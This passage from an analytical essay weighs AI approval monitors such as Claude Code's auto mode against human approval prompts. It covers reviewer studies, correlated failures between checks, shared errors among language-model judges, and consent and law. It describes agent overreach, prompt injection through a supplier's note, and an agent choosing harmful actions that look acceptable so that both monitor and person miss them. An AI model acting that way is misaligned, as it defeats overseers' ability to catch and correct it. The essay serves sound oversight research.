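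People also didn't judge every action in sessions with manual approval. Many users had standing rules that let almost any command run without a prompt, and auto mode suspends those rules. Some of the gap may come from suspending them rather than from better judgement by the monitor. This matters a great deal when deciding whether a monitor is better than a person who looks at the request, but not when deciding which mode leaves users safer in actual use.

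A user may knowingly approve an action they never asked for, and Anthropic doesn't explain how its grader treated such cases. If the grader counted them as unrequested harm, they would raise the figure for manual approval, where users have more chances to approve such actions.

Random assignment would remove the distortion caused by users' choices. Without it, Anthropic could compare plans in its own rollout. Auto mode became the default on some plans on August 14 but stayed optional for enterprise customers. If serious harm per session then decreased on those plans but not among enterprise customers, the change of default would be the most likely explanation.

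### People supervising a simulated day

*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, by Ting Yan, had no company sponsor, and Yan registered the analysis in advance. In the study, 113 people from outside the software industry supervised an assistant through a simulated day of email, travel and errands. The assistant proposed 18 actions. Eleven were necessary for the assigned tasks, such as booking a $35 ride to the airport, and seven were overreach, such as buying a $25 lounge pass, reading private messages or permanently deleting an old timesheet.

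Thirty-four people approved or refused every action. Another 44 worked with automated triage, in which a model allowed some actions and passed the rest to the person. The remaining 35 first set standing rules for four kinds of action: spending, sending or publishing, deleting, and reading private information. They chose to allow each kind, forbid it, or have the assistant ask.

People who decided on every action blocked 59.6% of the overreach and 5.9% of the necessary actions. People with triage blocked 53.9% and 3.1%. Groups of this size can easily differ by six points through chance, and the people with triage were less likely to block either kind of action. Measured by sensitivity, both groups distinguished overreach from necessary actions about equally well.

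The 53.9% reflects people's decisions, not the hit rate of a monitor like auto mode's, because the model in Yan's study never blocked anything. It sent all seven overreach actions to the person, along with three of the eleven necessary ones, so overreach ran under triage only when a person approved it. If the model had blocked those ten actions itself, it would have stopped all the overreach, but also three necessary actions, including the ride to the airport. A false-alarm rate of 27% would be hard to tolerate, and seven actions judged once each are too few to estimate a hit rate. Still, the result casts doubt on the assumption that a person makes a good second check, since people approved nearly half of the overreach the model flagged.

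Users' own rules did worst, blocking only 39.6% of the overreach. Participants chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, so most decisions came back to them as prompts. They approved two-thirds of the overreach in those prompts. A person had approved 133 of the 148 overreach actions that ran in this group. The experiment can't show why these participants approved more than the others did.

But some approvals of overreach were not mistakes. Of the 34 people who decided on every action, 30 let the assistant call the airport to confirm the flight, which wasn't part of the task. Only 7 let it post publicly that the user was travelling. Yan counted actions outside the assigned task as overreach, but a user may welcome something extra and consent to it by clicking "allow". Excluding the airport call, the people who decided on every action blocked about 68% of the overreach.

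### Why people caught so much more

These people stopped overreach more than four times as often as Anthropic's testers stopped dangerous commands, even though the overreach was mostly milder. The two groups worked under different conditions. These people saw overreach in 7 of 18 requests, while each tester saw one dangerous command in a whole session. They read plain descriptions such as "Read your recent bank transactions", with the recipient or amount where relevant, and made at most 18 decisions in a study that took about 11 minutes. Yan told them their job was to make decisions as if supervising a new assistant, whereas the testers were busy with a coding task.

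The frequency of harmful requests is probably not the whole explanation. Overreach made up seven of every ten requests under triage, compared with seven of 18 for people who decided on everything. Even so, people with triage did not refuse a larger share of the overreaching requests.

*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives a better idea of how much the information in a prompt matters. In the study, 80 volunteers each made 12 decisions about requests from an agent doing office work, and half of the requests were harmful. In one scenario, the user tells the agent to send an outside auditor only summary totals. Hidden instructions in a supplier's note lead the agent to copy the raw invoice rows into a file, and it then asks permission to send that file to the auditor. The recipient is allowed and the file name is unremarkable, so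 anyone who doesn't know how the agent made the file can't see the harm.

Each volunteer saw one of four kinds of prompt. With a short description of the action, people stopped 45% of the harmful requests. Adding the exact details of the command raised this to 57%, and adding the user's original instruction and a full log of earlier steps raised it to 68%. People stopped 76% when the prompt contained the same facts as the log but stated their combined effect in a sentence, for instance that the file came from raw invoice rows and would go to the auditor.

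They also refused more legitimate requests, 14.2% compared with 8.3% for the short prompt, so some of the gain came from greater suspicion. By the signal detection formulas, suspicion alone would have raised the hit rate from 45% to about 57%, and better judgement accounts for the rest. Most of the improvement came from giving people the facts. The further gain from organising those facts could be chance, since Hossain and colleagues tested only 20 people per version.

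| Experiment | Harmful requests | Harmful stopped | Harmless stopped | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paid testers, dangerous command | One per session | 13.6% | Not published | Unknown |
| Simulated day, person decides everything | 7 of 18 | 59.6% | 5.9% | 1.8 |
| Simulated day, model triage first | 7 of 10 shown | 53.9% | 3.1% | 2.0 |
| Office work, short prompt | Half | 45.0% | 8.3% | 1.3 |
| Office work, combined effect stated | Half | 75.8% | 14.2% | 1.8 |

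The rows come from different people judging different actions, so small differences between experiments mean little. But human hit rates vary too much for 13.6% to be a general figure for what people can do.

The good results all come from conditions that favour human reviewers. Half or nearly half of the requests were harmful, and Hossain and colleagues warn that professional reviewers who rarely see violations may behave differently. They call for studies that vary how common violations are. Better prompts also take longer, with a median decision time of 33 seconds for the best prompt and 16 seconds for the short one. At 33 seconds each, 200 requests a day would take a developer almost two hours.

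Hossain and colleagues also built a monitor that records where each file's contents came from and checks the result against the user's instructions. In a separate test, it detected 107 of 120 violations (89.2%) and raised false alarms on 5 of 120 harmless cases. The monitor and the volunteers were not tested on the same set of cases, so its apparently better results are not directly comparable with any of the human ones. The monitor also had a complete and trustworthy record of the agent's steps, which many real systems lack. When Hossain and colleagues withheld part of that record, the monitor detected 51 of the 80 violations that depended on earlier steps, down from 69 with the full record.

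Anthropic compared its monitor with Claude Code's existing approval prompts. Nobody has yet tested a monitor against people who see only a handful of well-explained requests a day, using the same actions for both and keeping harmful actions as rare as they are in practice. For consequential actions, having a person review a few well-explained requests may be the real alternative to removing human approval.

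### The average user or the careful expert

A monitor can be safer than most users but less safe than the best ones, so the result of a comparison depends on which users the monitor is compared with. Anthropic's August announcement describes months of testing whether auto mode is at least as safe as "an average user clicking through prompts". Cat Wu of Anthropic had used the same standard a month earlier in a public conversation with Willison, saying that the main risks were far lower than with the average human reviewer.

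This is a sensible standard for a default. Vonk (2026), who had already chosen auto mode, notes in *Auto mode becomes the default in Claude Code* that a default also applies to everyone who never thought about it. A company that sets a default for all its users should compare what those users actually do with what the monitor would do. If it required the monitor to match an ideal reviewer, it could leave most people with a weaker check than the monitor would have given them.

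The case for the stricter standard comes partly from Anthropic. Resilient Cyber's *the human in the loop illusion*, a security newsletter article, points to the company's warning that auto mode shouldn't simply replace careful reviewers of critical infrastructure. An organisation that already employs such reviewers gains nothing from learning that its monitor beats a distracted programmer, because the monitor would be replacing the careful reviewers.

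The average also doesn't show who would gain or lose from switching to the monitor. Each of Anthropic's testers saw only one dangerous command, so the 13.6% average could mean either that every tester had about a one-in-seven chance of stopping it, or that about one tester in seven would have stopped any such command and the rest none. In the first case, everyone is safer with the monitor. In the second, the careful minority would lose some protection, because they would have stopped every dangerous command and the monitor misses some. However, the monitor did stop all but 6 of the 143 commands that testers stopped.

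Wu and colleagues asked developers how much independence they gave their coding agents in 11 kinds of work. Differences between developers explained 28% of the variation in their answers, while differences between kinds of work explained only 2%. How closely a developer supervises an agent may therefore depend more on their general habits than on the type of task.

Careful review is less common than the stricter standard suggests. Among the same respondents, 65 worked on systems where a failure could cause physical, medical or operational harm. For six of seven types of action, they reported approving without close review more often than other developers did. These are self-reports, and such developers may have other safeguards, but working on a critical system evidently doesn't make people review actions carefully.

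Expertise and confidence don't guarantee good oversight either. In *Are You Sure?* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026), 303 people worked with an agent that an attacker had secretly compromised. Fewer than one in ten noticed, and in some tasks experts were easier to deceive than other participants. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 people completed programming tasks with an agent that sometimes introduced defects. They readily recognised visible failures but often missed silent defects while feeling highly confident. In both studies, people judged an agent's work as a whole rather than individual permission requests. The analysts who usually followed the agent's preference in the trial by Herdağdelen and colleagues were also experts.

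The same person's care can also vary from one request to the next. The practitioners whom Salerno and colleagues studied adjusted their scrutiny to the importance of the task, the possible consequences, their trust in the agent and the time available. The useful comparison for automated approval is therefore the review that each kind of request would actually get from the people who would receive it. An organisation that claims its reviewers are careful should measure their hit rate and false-alarm rate, as it would for a monitor.

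How much a person must read to match a monitor depends on the actions. Suppose a careful person stops 95% of the harmful requests they read and approves the rest unread. On commands like those in Anthropic's experiment, they would need to read about 94% of all requests to match the monitor's 89%. On ambiguous requests like those in AmPermBench, where the April 2026 version of the monitor stopped 30% of the harmful actions it reviewed, they would need to read only about one in three. Nobody has measured the 95% figure for agent actions, and false alarms would change the comparison. But even a rather inattentive programmer who knows which branches belong to colleagues could judge those branch deletions better than that monitor did, yet be much worse at catching a dangerous command in the middle of a long session.

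## When two checks miss the same action

A team that doesn't fully trust either its programmers or its monitor could use both. The monitor would judge each action first, and a person would approve whatever it let through. This second check helps only if the person catches harmful actions that the monitor misses. Otherwise, it takes time without preventing any harm. Premise 3 of the case for removal is that people would not have caught the monitor's misses, and that those misses don't affect many users at once.

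### The arithmetic of joint misses

Suppose one check misses a share m₁ of harmful actions and another misses a share m₂. A harmful action runs only if both miss it, and the share that gets through is:

joint misses = m₁m₂ + covariance

The covariance measures how much the two sets of misses overlap beyond what chance would produce. *Modelling software design diversity* (Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, 2001) gives the same formula for two programs that do the same job. If the misses are independent, the covariance is zero. Two checks that each stop 90% of harmful actions would then stop 99% together, because both would miss only 10% of 10%, or 1%.

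Now suppose that 875 of 1,000 harmful actions are obvious and neither check ever misses them. Each check misses 80% of the other 125, or 100 actions, so each still has a hit rate of 90%. Even if the checks decide independently on each hard action, they both miss 64% of the hard actions, or 80. The pair therefore stops 92% of the harmful actions instead of 99%. Eight times as many get through as would if the misses were independent across all 1,000, and the covariance of the misses is 8% − 1% = 7%.

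Two checks have correlated failures when they miss the same action more often than they would if their errors were independent. If each check stops 90% of harmful actions, the two together can stop anywhere from 90% to 100%, depending on how much their misses overlap. We therefore can't tell how well they work together from their separate rates.

### Why separately built checks fail together

The two checks' misses coincide in the example because some actions are hard for both, even though the checks don't communicate or copy each other. Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, proved a general version of this for programs that separate teams write to the same specification. They defined an input's difficulty as the share of all the programs people might write that would fail on it. When two teams work independently, the covariance of their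 programs' failures equals the variance of difficulty across inputs, which is zero only if every input is equally hard.

Knight and Leveson found this overlap in a 1986 experiment, *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. They had 27 students at two universities each write a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor. Each program had to pass 200 tests before the researchers ran it on a million more, and most succeeded on over 99.9% of those. If the programs had failed independently, more than one would have failed on about 126 tests. Instead, more than one failed on 1,255 tests, and on two of those, eight programs failed at once.

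In one of the subtler shared faults, four students compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which gives wrong answers in borderline cases when the computer rounds its numbers. The shared faults that Knight and Leveson first analysed all appeared at both universities, so a single course or teacher doesn't explain them. Even so, Littlewood and colleagues report that groups of three programs deciding by majority were on average about ten times as reliable as single programs, though some groups did worse than some single programs.

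Approvers probably also find the same cases hard. *Critical or Compliant?* (2025) tested how well people and language models find errors in chains of reasoning, and omissions were the hardest for both. If an agent changes a database without first backing it up, the command it proposes may be ordinary, and nothing on the screen shows that the backup is missing.

Eckhardt and Lee also assumed that inputs arrive at random, regardless of which ones the programs get wrong. An agent that aims to look harmless breaks this assumption, because it would choose actions that seem acceptable to any reviewer. In the example, an agent that proposed only the hard actions would get 64% of them past both checks, compared with 8% for an agent whose harmful actions were a random mix. Joint miss rates measured on ordinary mistakes are therefore a poor guide to how often both checks would miss such an agent's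 harmful actions.

### What the testers added to the monitor

In the experiment with 1,053 testers, the testers and the monitor judged the same dangerous commands, so their misses can be compared command by command. Anthropic reports that the monitor blocked 800 commands that testers approved, while testers stopped 6 that the monitor allowed.

| | Tester stopped it | Tester approved it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
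| Monitor blocked it | 137 | 800 | 937 |
| Monitor allowed it | 6 | 110 | 116 |
| Total | 143 | 910 | 1,053 |

If the testers' and the monitor's errors had been independent, about 100 commands would have got past both (910 × 116 / 1,053), but 110 did. The excess is small, but it means that the testers caught only 6 of the monitor's 116 misses instead of about 16. They stopped 14.6% of the commands that the monitor blocked and only 5.2% of those that it allowed. Chance would rarely produce this difference if the commands were all different, though it could more easily do so if the experiment reused a few commands many times.

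Together, the two checks stopped 943 commands, or 89.6%, compared with 89.0% for the monitor alone. If their errors had been independent, they would have stopped 90.5%. The testers added little mainly because they stopped so few commands overall, and their overlap with the monitor reduced their contribution further.

We can put a price on that contribution. The harm that an extra check prevents must average at least:

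cost per prompt / (base rate × share of harmful actions that only the extra check stops)

Suppose one action in 1,000 is harmful and each prompt takes 10 cents' worth of attention. The share of harmful actions that only the person stops is 6/1,053, or 0.57%, so each extra catch takes about 175,500 prompts. The harm prevented must therefore average about $17,500 per catch to justify the prompts. If the person also refuses 3% of harmless requests, and each refusal costs a dollar, that figure rises to about $22,800. Without a monitor, the same person would catch one harmful action in about 7,400 prompts, and an average harm of $740 would justify the attention.

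Because the calculation rests on six catches, sampling error alone allows a range of about $8,000 to $48,000. The true figure could also be higher, because no monitor screened the requests before the testers saw them. With a monitor in place, only about one in 9,000 requests that reached the person would be harmful, and people find rare targets harder to spot. They may also read less carefully if they know something has already checked the command.

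If a careful reviewer stops 95% of the harmful actions the monitor misses and each prompt costs a dollar, asking them is worthwhile once the average harm exceeds about $9,600. If they review only a type of action that is harmful one time in 50, that threshold falls to about $480.

It also falls where the person knows something that the monitor doesn't. In a test by Ji et al., the monitor stopped only 5 of 22 harmful branch deletions. Suppose a programmer caught half of the other 17 by recognising that the branches belonged to colleagues. If each prompt costs a dollar and one deletion in 1,000 is harmful, asking that programmer would save money if a harmful deletion cost more than about $2,600 on average.

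Littlewood and colleagues describe an even better case, in which each check is good at exactly what the other does poorly. The covariance is then negative, and the pair does better than it would if the checks failed independently. A programmer who knows who owns each branch but skims long commands might complement a monitor with the opposite weaknesses. But Littlewood and colleagues warn against assuming how much failures overlap, so a team would have to measure it.

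### Shared mistakes among language models

A second model costs much less than a person, but it may miss the same actions as the monitor because language models tend to make the same mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared over 350 models, mostly on multiple-choice questions. On one public leaderboard, when two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. More accurate models had more errors in common, even when different companies had built them.

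Newer models show the same pattern when they judge other models' work. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) asked models which of two answers was better. GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were each right 91% to 93% of the time, but they erred together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. The correlation between their errors was 0.56, where 0 means no relation and 1 means identical errors. If two monitors each caught 90% of harmful actions and their misses were this correlated, together they would stop about 94%.

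Adding judges helps less when their errors are correlated. If the average error correlation is ρ, n judges provide about as much evidence as n / [1 + (n − 1)ρ] independent judges. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim made ten judges from five smaller models, each with two different prompts. The correlation was only 0.21, but the ten judges provided about as much evidence as 3.5 independent ones.

*Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026) found less overlap. Three leading models checked agents' work against lists of requirements, and their errors overlapped by only 16% on research tasks and 21% on coding tasks. That doesn't make the errors independent, because two judges that each err on a random 10% of cases would overlap by only about 5%. Some of the difference between the models' errors also came from how strict they were. On coding tasks, GPT-5.4 often treated optional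 things as required, while the other two sometimes overlooked missing steps. Adding a stricter monitor would catch more harmful actions, but it would also block more harmless ones.

These models all judged answers or finished work, so the exact correlations may not hold for permission requests. Still, they make it a bad default to assume that two checks will err independently.

The agent is also a model, and its monitor often comes from the same company. In *Self-Attribution Bias*, Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) asked ten models to rate the risk or correctness of actions. Models tended to rate an action more favourably when it appeared as their own earlier turn in a conversation than when a user presented it in a new conversation. In one test, this made a model five times as likely to approve a code patch that followed an injected instruction. Simply telling the model that it had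 written the patch did not cause the bias, and longer reasoning did not reliably reduce it. Claude Code and Codex both run the monitor separately from the agent, which should avoid much of this bias.

Separating the monitor from the agent can't correct a mistake that the same model would make again from scratch. In *Verification Mirage* (2026), six models judged wrong answers to questions about medical images. Each model was more likely to accept its own wrong answers than other models' wrong answers, even after an adjustment for how lenient each judge was and how easily each model's errors passed. Similarly, if an agent takes "old branches" to include some that colleagues still use, a monitor built on the same model may interpret the phrase the same way.

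### What makes a second check useful

A check by the same model can still find errors because, as *VeriHarness* (2026) points out, the checker has a narrower task than the agent and can look up a specific fact that the agent never consulted. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, examined 95 failed runs by teams of agents and found that 72% contained evidence against the error before the failure. In 88% of those runs, no agent acted on it. A check that only had to look for contradictions might have noticed the evidence, but a study of failed runs can't show how often it would also have objected to successful ones. A language model did the classification.

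Using a different model for the second check may help, but it is hard to tell whether the gain comes from the model being different or being better. Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, planted 150 errors in code, tutorials and scripts that Claude Opus 4.6 had written. Two separate reviews by Claude together found 64 of the errors, while one review by Claude and one by GPT-5.4 found 85. The mixed pair missed 65, more than the 54 expected if their misses were independent, so the two models still tended to miss some of the same errors. But a single review by GPT-5.4 also found 64, and two reviews by GPT-5.4 did about as well as the mixed pair, so the gain may have come from GPT-5.4 being a stronger reviewer. The study was small and relied on automatic matching to decide which errors a review had found.

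Pairing strong models with weaker ones reduces the overlap in their errors. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim found an error correlation of only 0.07 between leading models and smaller open ones, and adding five small models to six leading ones doubled the independent evidence. But less accurate checks can also add errors. The majority vote of all eleven models was right 91.5% of the time, slightly less than the 93.3% for GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 alone.

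Combining different checking methods has had mixed results. *Theoria* (2026) compared a method that checks an argument step by step with models that judge it as a whole, and found little overlap in their errors. Accepting an answer only when both approved raised the share of accepted answers that were correct by 4 to 5 percentage points, to 95–96%, but fewer than half of the answers passed both checks. By contrast, *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that models built specifically for scoring made errors in the same places as general language models, so using one to back up the other gained little.

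A more specific cause of joint misses is that both checks read the same information. *Correlated Failures of AI Approval Monitors* (Zanolini, 2026) found that monitors reading the same evidence tend to be fooled together, and that it helps to use separate sources of evidence and a fixed rule that persuasive text cannot override. Claude Code's injection detector and its monitor already read different material, which Anthropic argues makes it much harder to get past both than past either one. Both could still fail if the user has unknowingly pasted in the harmful instruction.

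A team can list the gaps in a fixed rule in advance. If the server refuses to delete protected branches, neither a persuasive explanation nor an ambiguous request can change the result. The rule does not cover a branch that nobody thought to protect, so the team still depends on the monitor or the person there.

### One flaw and many users

A monitor can also miss the same action for many people at once. Suppose a popular software package contains hidden instructions, and the agents of 1,000 users all propose the same harmful command. If each user independently has the testers' 13.6% chance of stopping it, about 864 of the commands run. A monitor that stops 89% of such commands lets 110 run on average. But if its decision depends only on the command, it treats all 1,000 the same way, so 11 attacks in 100 harm every user and the rest harm nobody.

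The monitor is much safer on average than inattentive users, and its worst case is only slightly worse than what they suffer in every attack. If users were careful and each stopped 95% of harmful commands, about 50 of them would be harmed in every attack, which is fewer than the monitor's average and far fewer than its worst case. A company that insures all the users, or runs a service they all depend on, might prefer that smaller and more predictable loss.

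Real monitors are less uniform than this example. Their decisions vary somewhat even on identical input and depend partly on what each user has asked for, and organisations can add their own rules. But according to Anthropic's March article, the part of auto mode's instructions that interprets actions and consent is the same for everyone. In October 2026 Anthropic announced that auto mode would become the default in most of its Claude apps on three of its paid plans, so a flaw in those shared instructions could now affect people well beyond programming. Attackers can also buy the product and search for such a flaw before exploiting it against anyone else.

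When people don't all make the same mistake, some of them notice the attack. In the example, about 136 inattentive users would refuse the command, and one of them might warn the others. If the monitor misses it, every copy runs and there is no refusal to investigate. But once someone finds the flaw, the company can fix the monitor for all users at once, which it can't do with users' inattention.

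Users could spread the risk by choosing monitors from different companies, but shared errors would limit the benefit. Kim and colleagues simulated 20 employers who each interviewed the top quarter of applicants for the same job. If the employers had chosen at random, fewer than 1% of applicants would have received no interview. When each employer ranked applicants with a randomly selected language model, about 20% received none. Shared errors may not explain all of these rejections, since some applicants may have been poor candidates whom any employer would reject. An organisation that buys a second monitor to protect against a flaw in the first still needs to test both on the same harmful actions and count how many both miss.

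## Consent, responsibility and the law

An approval step may be worth keeping even if the person approving catches almost none of the harmful actions that a monitor misses. Premise 4 of the case for removal is that users and organisations can secure consent and responsibility by other means. Defenders of approval can object that only the user knows what they wanted, that someone must answer for the result, and that people affected by a decision have a right to have a human make it. These objections concern different people, so an approval step that meets one objection may not meet the others.

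### A payment only the user can judge

Suppose a user asks an agent to book a flight to a conference, and the agent finds a non-refundable ticket for $360 and a refundable one for $420. Neither purchase is dangerous, so a monitor's skill at recognising danger doesn't help it choose between them. If the user has never considered whether a refundable ticket is worth another $60, the monitor can't find the answer in earlier messages either, because the user will form a preference only when someone asks.

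An agent can often guess what the user wants instead of asking. If the user is equally likely to want either of two tickets, and getting the wrong one costs them $60, guessing costs them $30 on average, far more than a few seconds of their time is worth. If past bookings make the agent 99% sure, the average cost drops to 60 cents, and asking may not be worth the interruption.

But correctly guessing what a user wants doesn't give an agent permission to do it. A shop assistant who knows a customer's taste can't charge the customer's card for a coat without asking. The user can, however, give permission in advance. "Book any flight under $450" authorises both tickets and leaves the choice to the agent. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) from IMDA, Singapore's media and technology regulator, suggests letting users set an amount above which the agent must ask. Card issuers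 already exempt some small payments from checks.

An advance mandate can leave out conditions the user didn't think of. A $400 flight may meet the user's conditions but involve a night in an airport, which they would have ruled out if they had thought of it. People may also prefer not to decide in advance. In Yan's experiment, participants who wrote standing rules mostly told the assistant to ask. IMDA suggests also requiring approval for unusual choices, such as a delivery route twice as long as the median. Free cancellation helps too, because the user can reject the ticket after seeing it.

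The user's knowledge is therefore a good reason for an agent to ask for approval when an action falls outside its mandate, it can't confidently infer what the user wants, and the result would be hard to undo. That knowledge is little reason to ask about 200 routine commands, because the user has no preference about most of them.

### A deletion the approver did not understand

Suppose an office worker asks an agent to free some disk space. The agent displays a command that deletes every file nobody has opened for two years. The worker, who can't read shell commands, clicks "allow", and the command erases the company's only copies of its signed contracts. The worker is on record as having approved the deletion but had little ability to prevent it.

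Elish (2019) argues in *Moral Crumple Zones* that when a complex automated system fails, the nearest human operator can absorb the blame and so protect the technology. The title refers to the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver.

One of Elish's cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. A valve stuck open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct gauge for the water level, so the operators inferred it from another tank, which stayed full. They thought there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps, and part of the core melted. Newspapers blamed human error. Elish accepts that the operators made the accident worse, but points out that the information in the control room was misleading and that managers had ignored weeks of trouble with a clogged pipe.

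In 2018 a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona. The software had misidentified the pedestrian, and Uber's system had disabled the car's built-in automatic braking. Press coverage soon turned to the safety driver, who had been looking down. When Elish wrote, the driver was facing possible manslaughter charges.

Blame doesn't always fall on the operator. When a radiation machine called the Therac-25 overdosed patients, the technicians could not see that it had malfunctioned. By the time the press reported the accidents, months of inquiry had traced the fault to the manufacturer. An approval prompt makes the user easier to blame, because it gives them a visible moment of choice and a log can identify them within minutes.

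Some users do deserve the blame. A programmer who could have read a command but didn't had real control over the outcome, and expecting to be held responsible may make them read the next one. Elish's concept applies only where a person had limited control, and it concerns how the public assigns blame rather than who is legally liable.

Removing the approval step doesn't necessarily protect users from unfair blame either. In Claude Code, users accept responsibility in a dialog before they turn off its checks. They know even less about what they are accepting than someone asked to approve a command they can't read, because the agent hasn't proposed anything yet.

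Answering for a deletion means explaining it, making good the loss and preventing another. A log can help explain the deletion, and a contract or insurance policy can determine who pays. The people who control the agent's permissions and the backups are responsible for preventing a repeat. None of this requires a person to have approved the deletion beforehand. IMDA describes how the professional services firm PwC Singapore divides responsibility for agents that draft reports. One person answers for whether the use is appropriate, a technical team answers for building and monitoring the system, and specialists check each draft before anyone relies on it. Similarly, the office worker's employer could answer for giving an agent access to the only copies of its contracts.

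Approval transfers responsibility fairly only if the approver understands the request and is free to refuse it. CodeBuddy, a coding agent from Tencent, explains complex commands in plain language, for instance that a command will back up a database without changing the original. Dan Leiva, a consultant quoted in TechTarget's *Human-in-the-loop shouldn't rubber-stamp decisions*, says approvers must be able to object without being penalised.

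### A benefits decision made by an agent

Suppose a welfare office uses an agent to read claims, collect records and decide whom to pay, and an official approves each decision. The official can't consent on the claimant's behalf, but can consider circumstances that the rules don't cover, such as a claimant who missed a deadline because they were in hospital. An official who approves without reading, as many people do after a long series of requests, doesn't consider those circumstances.

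In *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, Green (2021) argues that requiring an official to oversee an algorithm can make matters worse. Green surveyed 41 policy documents and concluded that they depend on oversight that people can't reliably provide. People often defer to algorithms, and when they overrule one, they tend to make the decision worse. The requirement still reassures legislators and the public, so an agency can adopt an algorithm it could not have defended otherwise.

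Green gives the example of State v. Loomis, a 2016 ruling in which Wisconsin's Supreme Court let judges consult COMPAS, a tool that scores a defendant's risk, as long as they used their own discretion. The court upheld the sentence because the judge would have imposed it without the score. Green sees a contradiction, since a tool that is not allowed to change any decision has no purpose. Green also argues that if the court would not allow COMPAS without human oversight, it had little evidence for allowing it with oversight.

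Oversight can also shift blame to the operator, as in Elish's cases. After a facial recognition system's false match led to a wrongful arrest in Detroit, the police chief blamed a sloppy investigation, although the chief had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time.

Green's objection would apply even if oversight were perfect. If officials corrected every error in an unjust surveillance system, opponents would find it harder to argue that the agency shouldn't use the system at all.

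Defenders of oversight can reply that if officials must approve each decision, their office needs agents that show their evidence, which gives suppliers a reason to build them. Better information does help reviewers, as it did the volunteers in Hossain and colleagues' experiment when prompts stated the combined effect of the agent's steps. Many of Green's examples also involve predictions that nobody can verify at the time, such as whether a defendant will reoffend, whereas an official can check whether an agent counted a claimant's income twice.

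But the duty creates this pressure only if ineffective review has consequences. Otherwise, the easiest way to comply is to add an approval button. Green would require an agency to show, before it adopts an algorithm, that people can oversee it effectively, and then to obtain public approval. Suppliers would still have a reason to build reviewable systems, but an agency could no longer cite an official's review as proof of safety without testing whether that review works.

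Green also rejects simply removing the human. Green argues that how much an agency should automate depends on how trustworthy the algorithm is and how much discretion the decision needs. By that standard, a reliable system could calculate a payment from fixed income limits largely by itself. Green warns that too much human involvement in such decisions could make them worse. Deciding whether a claimant had a good reason for missing an appointment requires discretion, so a person should normally do it.

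Another option is to let the agent decide and give claimants a right to contest the result. Officials then spend time only on people who want a review, and claimants can add facts the agent didn't have, but appeals help only those who file them. Suppose the agent refuses 2,000 of 10,000 claims, 200 of them wrongly. If 30% of the wrongly refused claimants appeal and all of them win, 140 still don't get their money. If an official instead reviewed every refusal before it took effect and caught only half the errors, 100 wouldn't get their money, and the official wouldn't need to review the 8,000 approvals. An appeal that succeeds after three months may also come too late to prevent an eviction.

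### What the law requires

European data protection law restricts automated decisions about people regardless of how accurate the decisions are. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. It makes exceptions for decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on the person's explicit consent. Even then, the person must be able to obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision.

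Putting a human at the end of the process doesn't always avoid this rule. In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called the SCHUFA judgment, the Court of Justice of the EU considered the case of a woman refused a loan after the credit agency SCHUFA supplied negative information about her. SCHUFA argued that its partners made the decisions. According to the German court that referred the case, however, a low score led banks to refuse a loan in almost all cases. The Court of Justice ruled that calculating a credit score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise the agency could escape the rule by leaving the last step to a lender, who couldn't explain the score.

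By the same reasoning, Article 22 may still apply to a welfare office that calls its agent's output a recommendation, if officials nearly always follow it. But the judgment doesn't specify how carefully an official must review a case. A high rate of agreement doesn't prove that officials review cases carelessly, because careful officials would also agree with an agent that is usually right.

The European Commission has proposed loosening Article 22. An early draft from the member states appeared to drop the changes to the article's structure, according to *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) by EDRi, a network of digital rights groups. The member states agreed their negotiating position in October 2026. White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* reports that they would next negotiate the final text. The existing article applies until those negotiations end.

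The UK changed its version in February 2026 from a general prohibition to a more permissive system based on safeguards, according to Erskine-Fox in *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*. A decision now counts as solely automated if it has no "meaningful human involvement". The UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), says in its draft guidance, *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), that the person involved should understand the system's limits, consider the relevant data, and have the authority to change the outcome before it takes effect. They should do this for every decision, so spot checks are not enough.

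Designing the system doesn't count as meaningful involvement. However, the ICO distinguishes a system that evaluates people from one that only applies a simple rule a human has set, such as a list of accepted payment cards. When a system only applies such a rule, the human has already made the decision.

A decision that fails the UK test can still be lawful, but the organisation must tell people about it and let them respond, obtain human intervention and contest the result. Stricter conditions apply to sensitive information such as health data, which many disability claims involve.

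The EU's AI Act regulates the design of systems rather than individual decisions. Its human oversight requirements cover "high-risk" systems, including those that public authorities use to assess eligibility for benefits. Most coding agents fall outside this category. The European Commission's *Article 14*, which gives the text as amended in July 2026, requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret and override its output, and stop the system.

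Article 14 also requires providers to help overseers remember that people may end up "automatically relying or over-relying on the output". In Wu and colleagues' survey, developers who knew of problems with agents more often approved actions without close review, so awareness may not be enough. *Automation bias in the AI Act* argues that the law puts this duty on providers without adequately addressing how design and context cause over-reliance, and that the duty will be hard to enforce.

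Only one part of Article 14 requires people to confirm each result. When a high-risk system identifies someone remotely from biometric data, such as their face, two competent people must separately verify the match before anyone acts on it. The law allows exceptions for policing, migration, border control and asylum.

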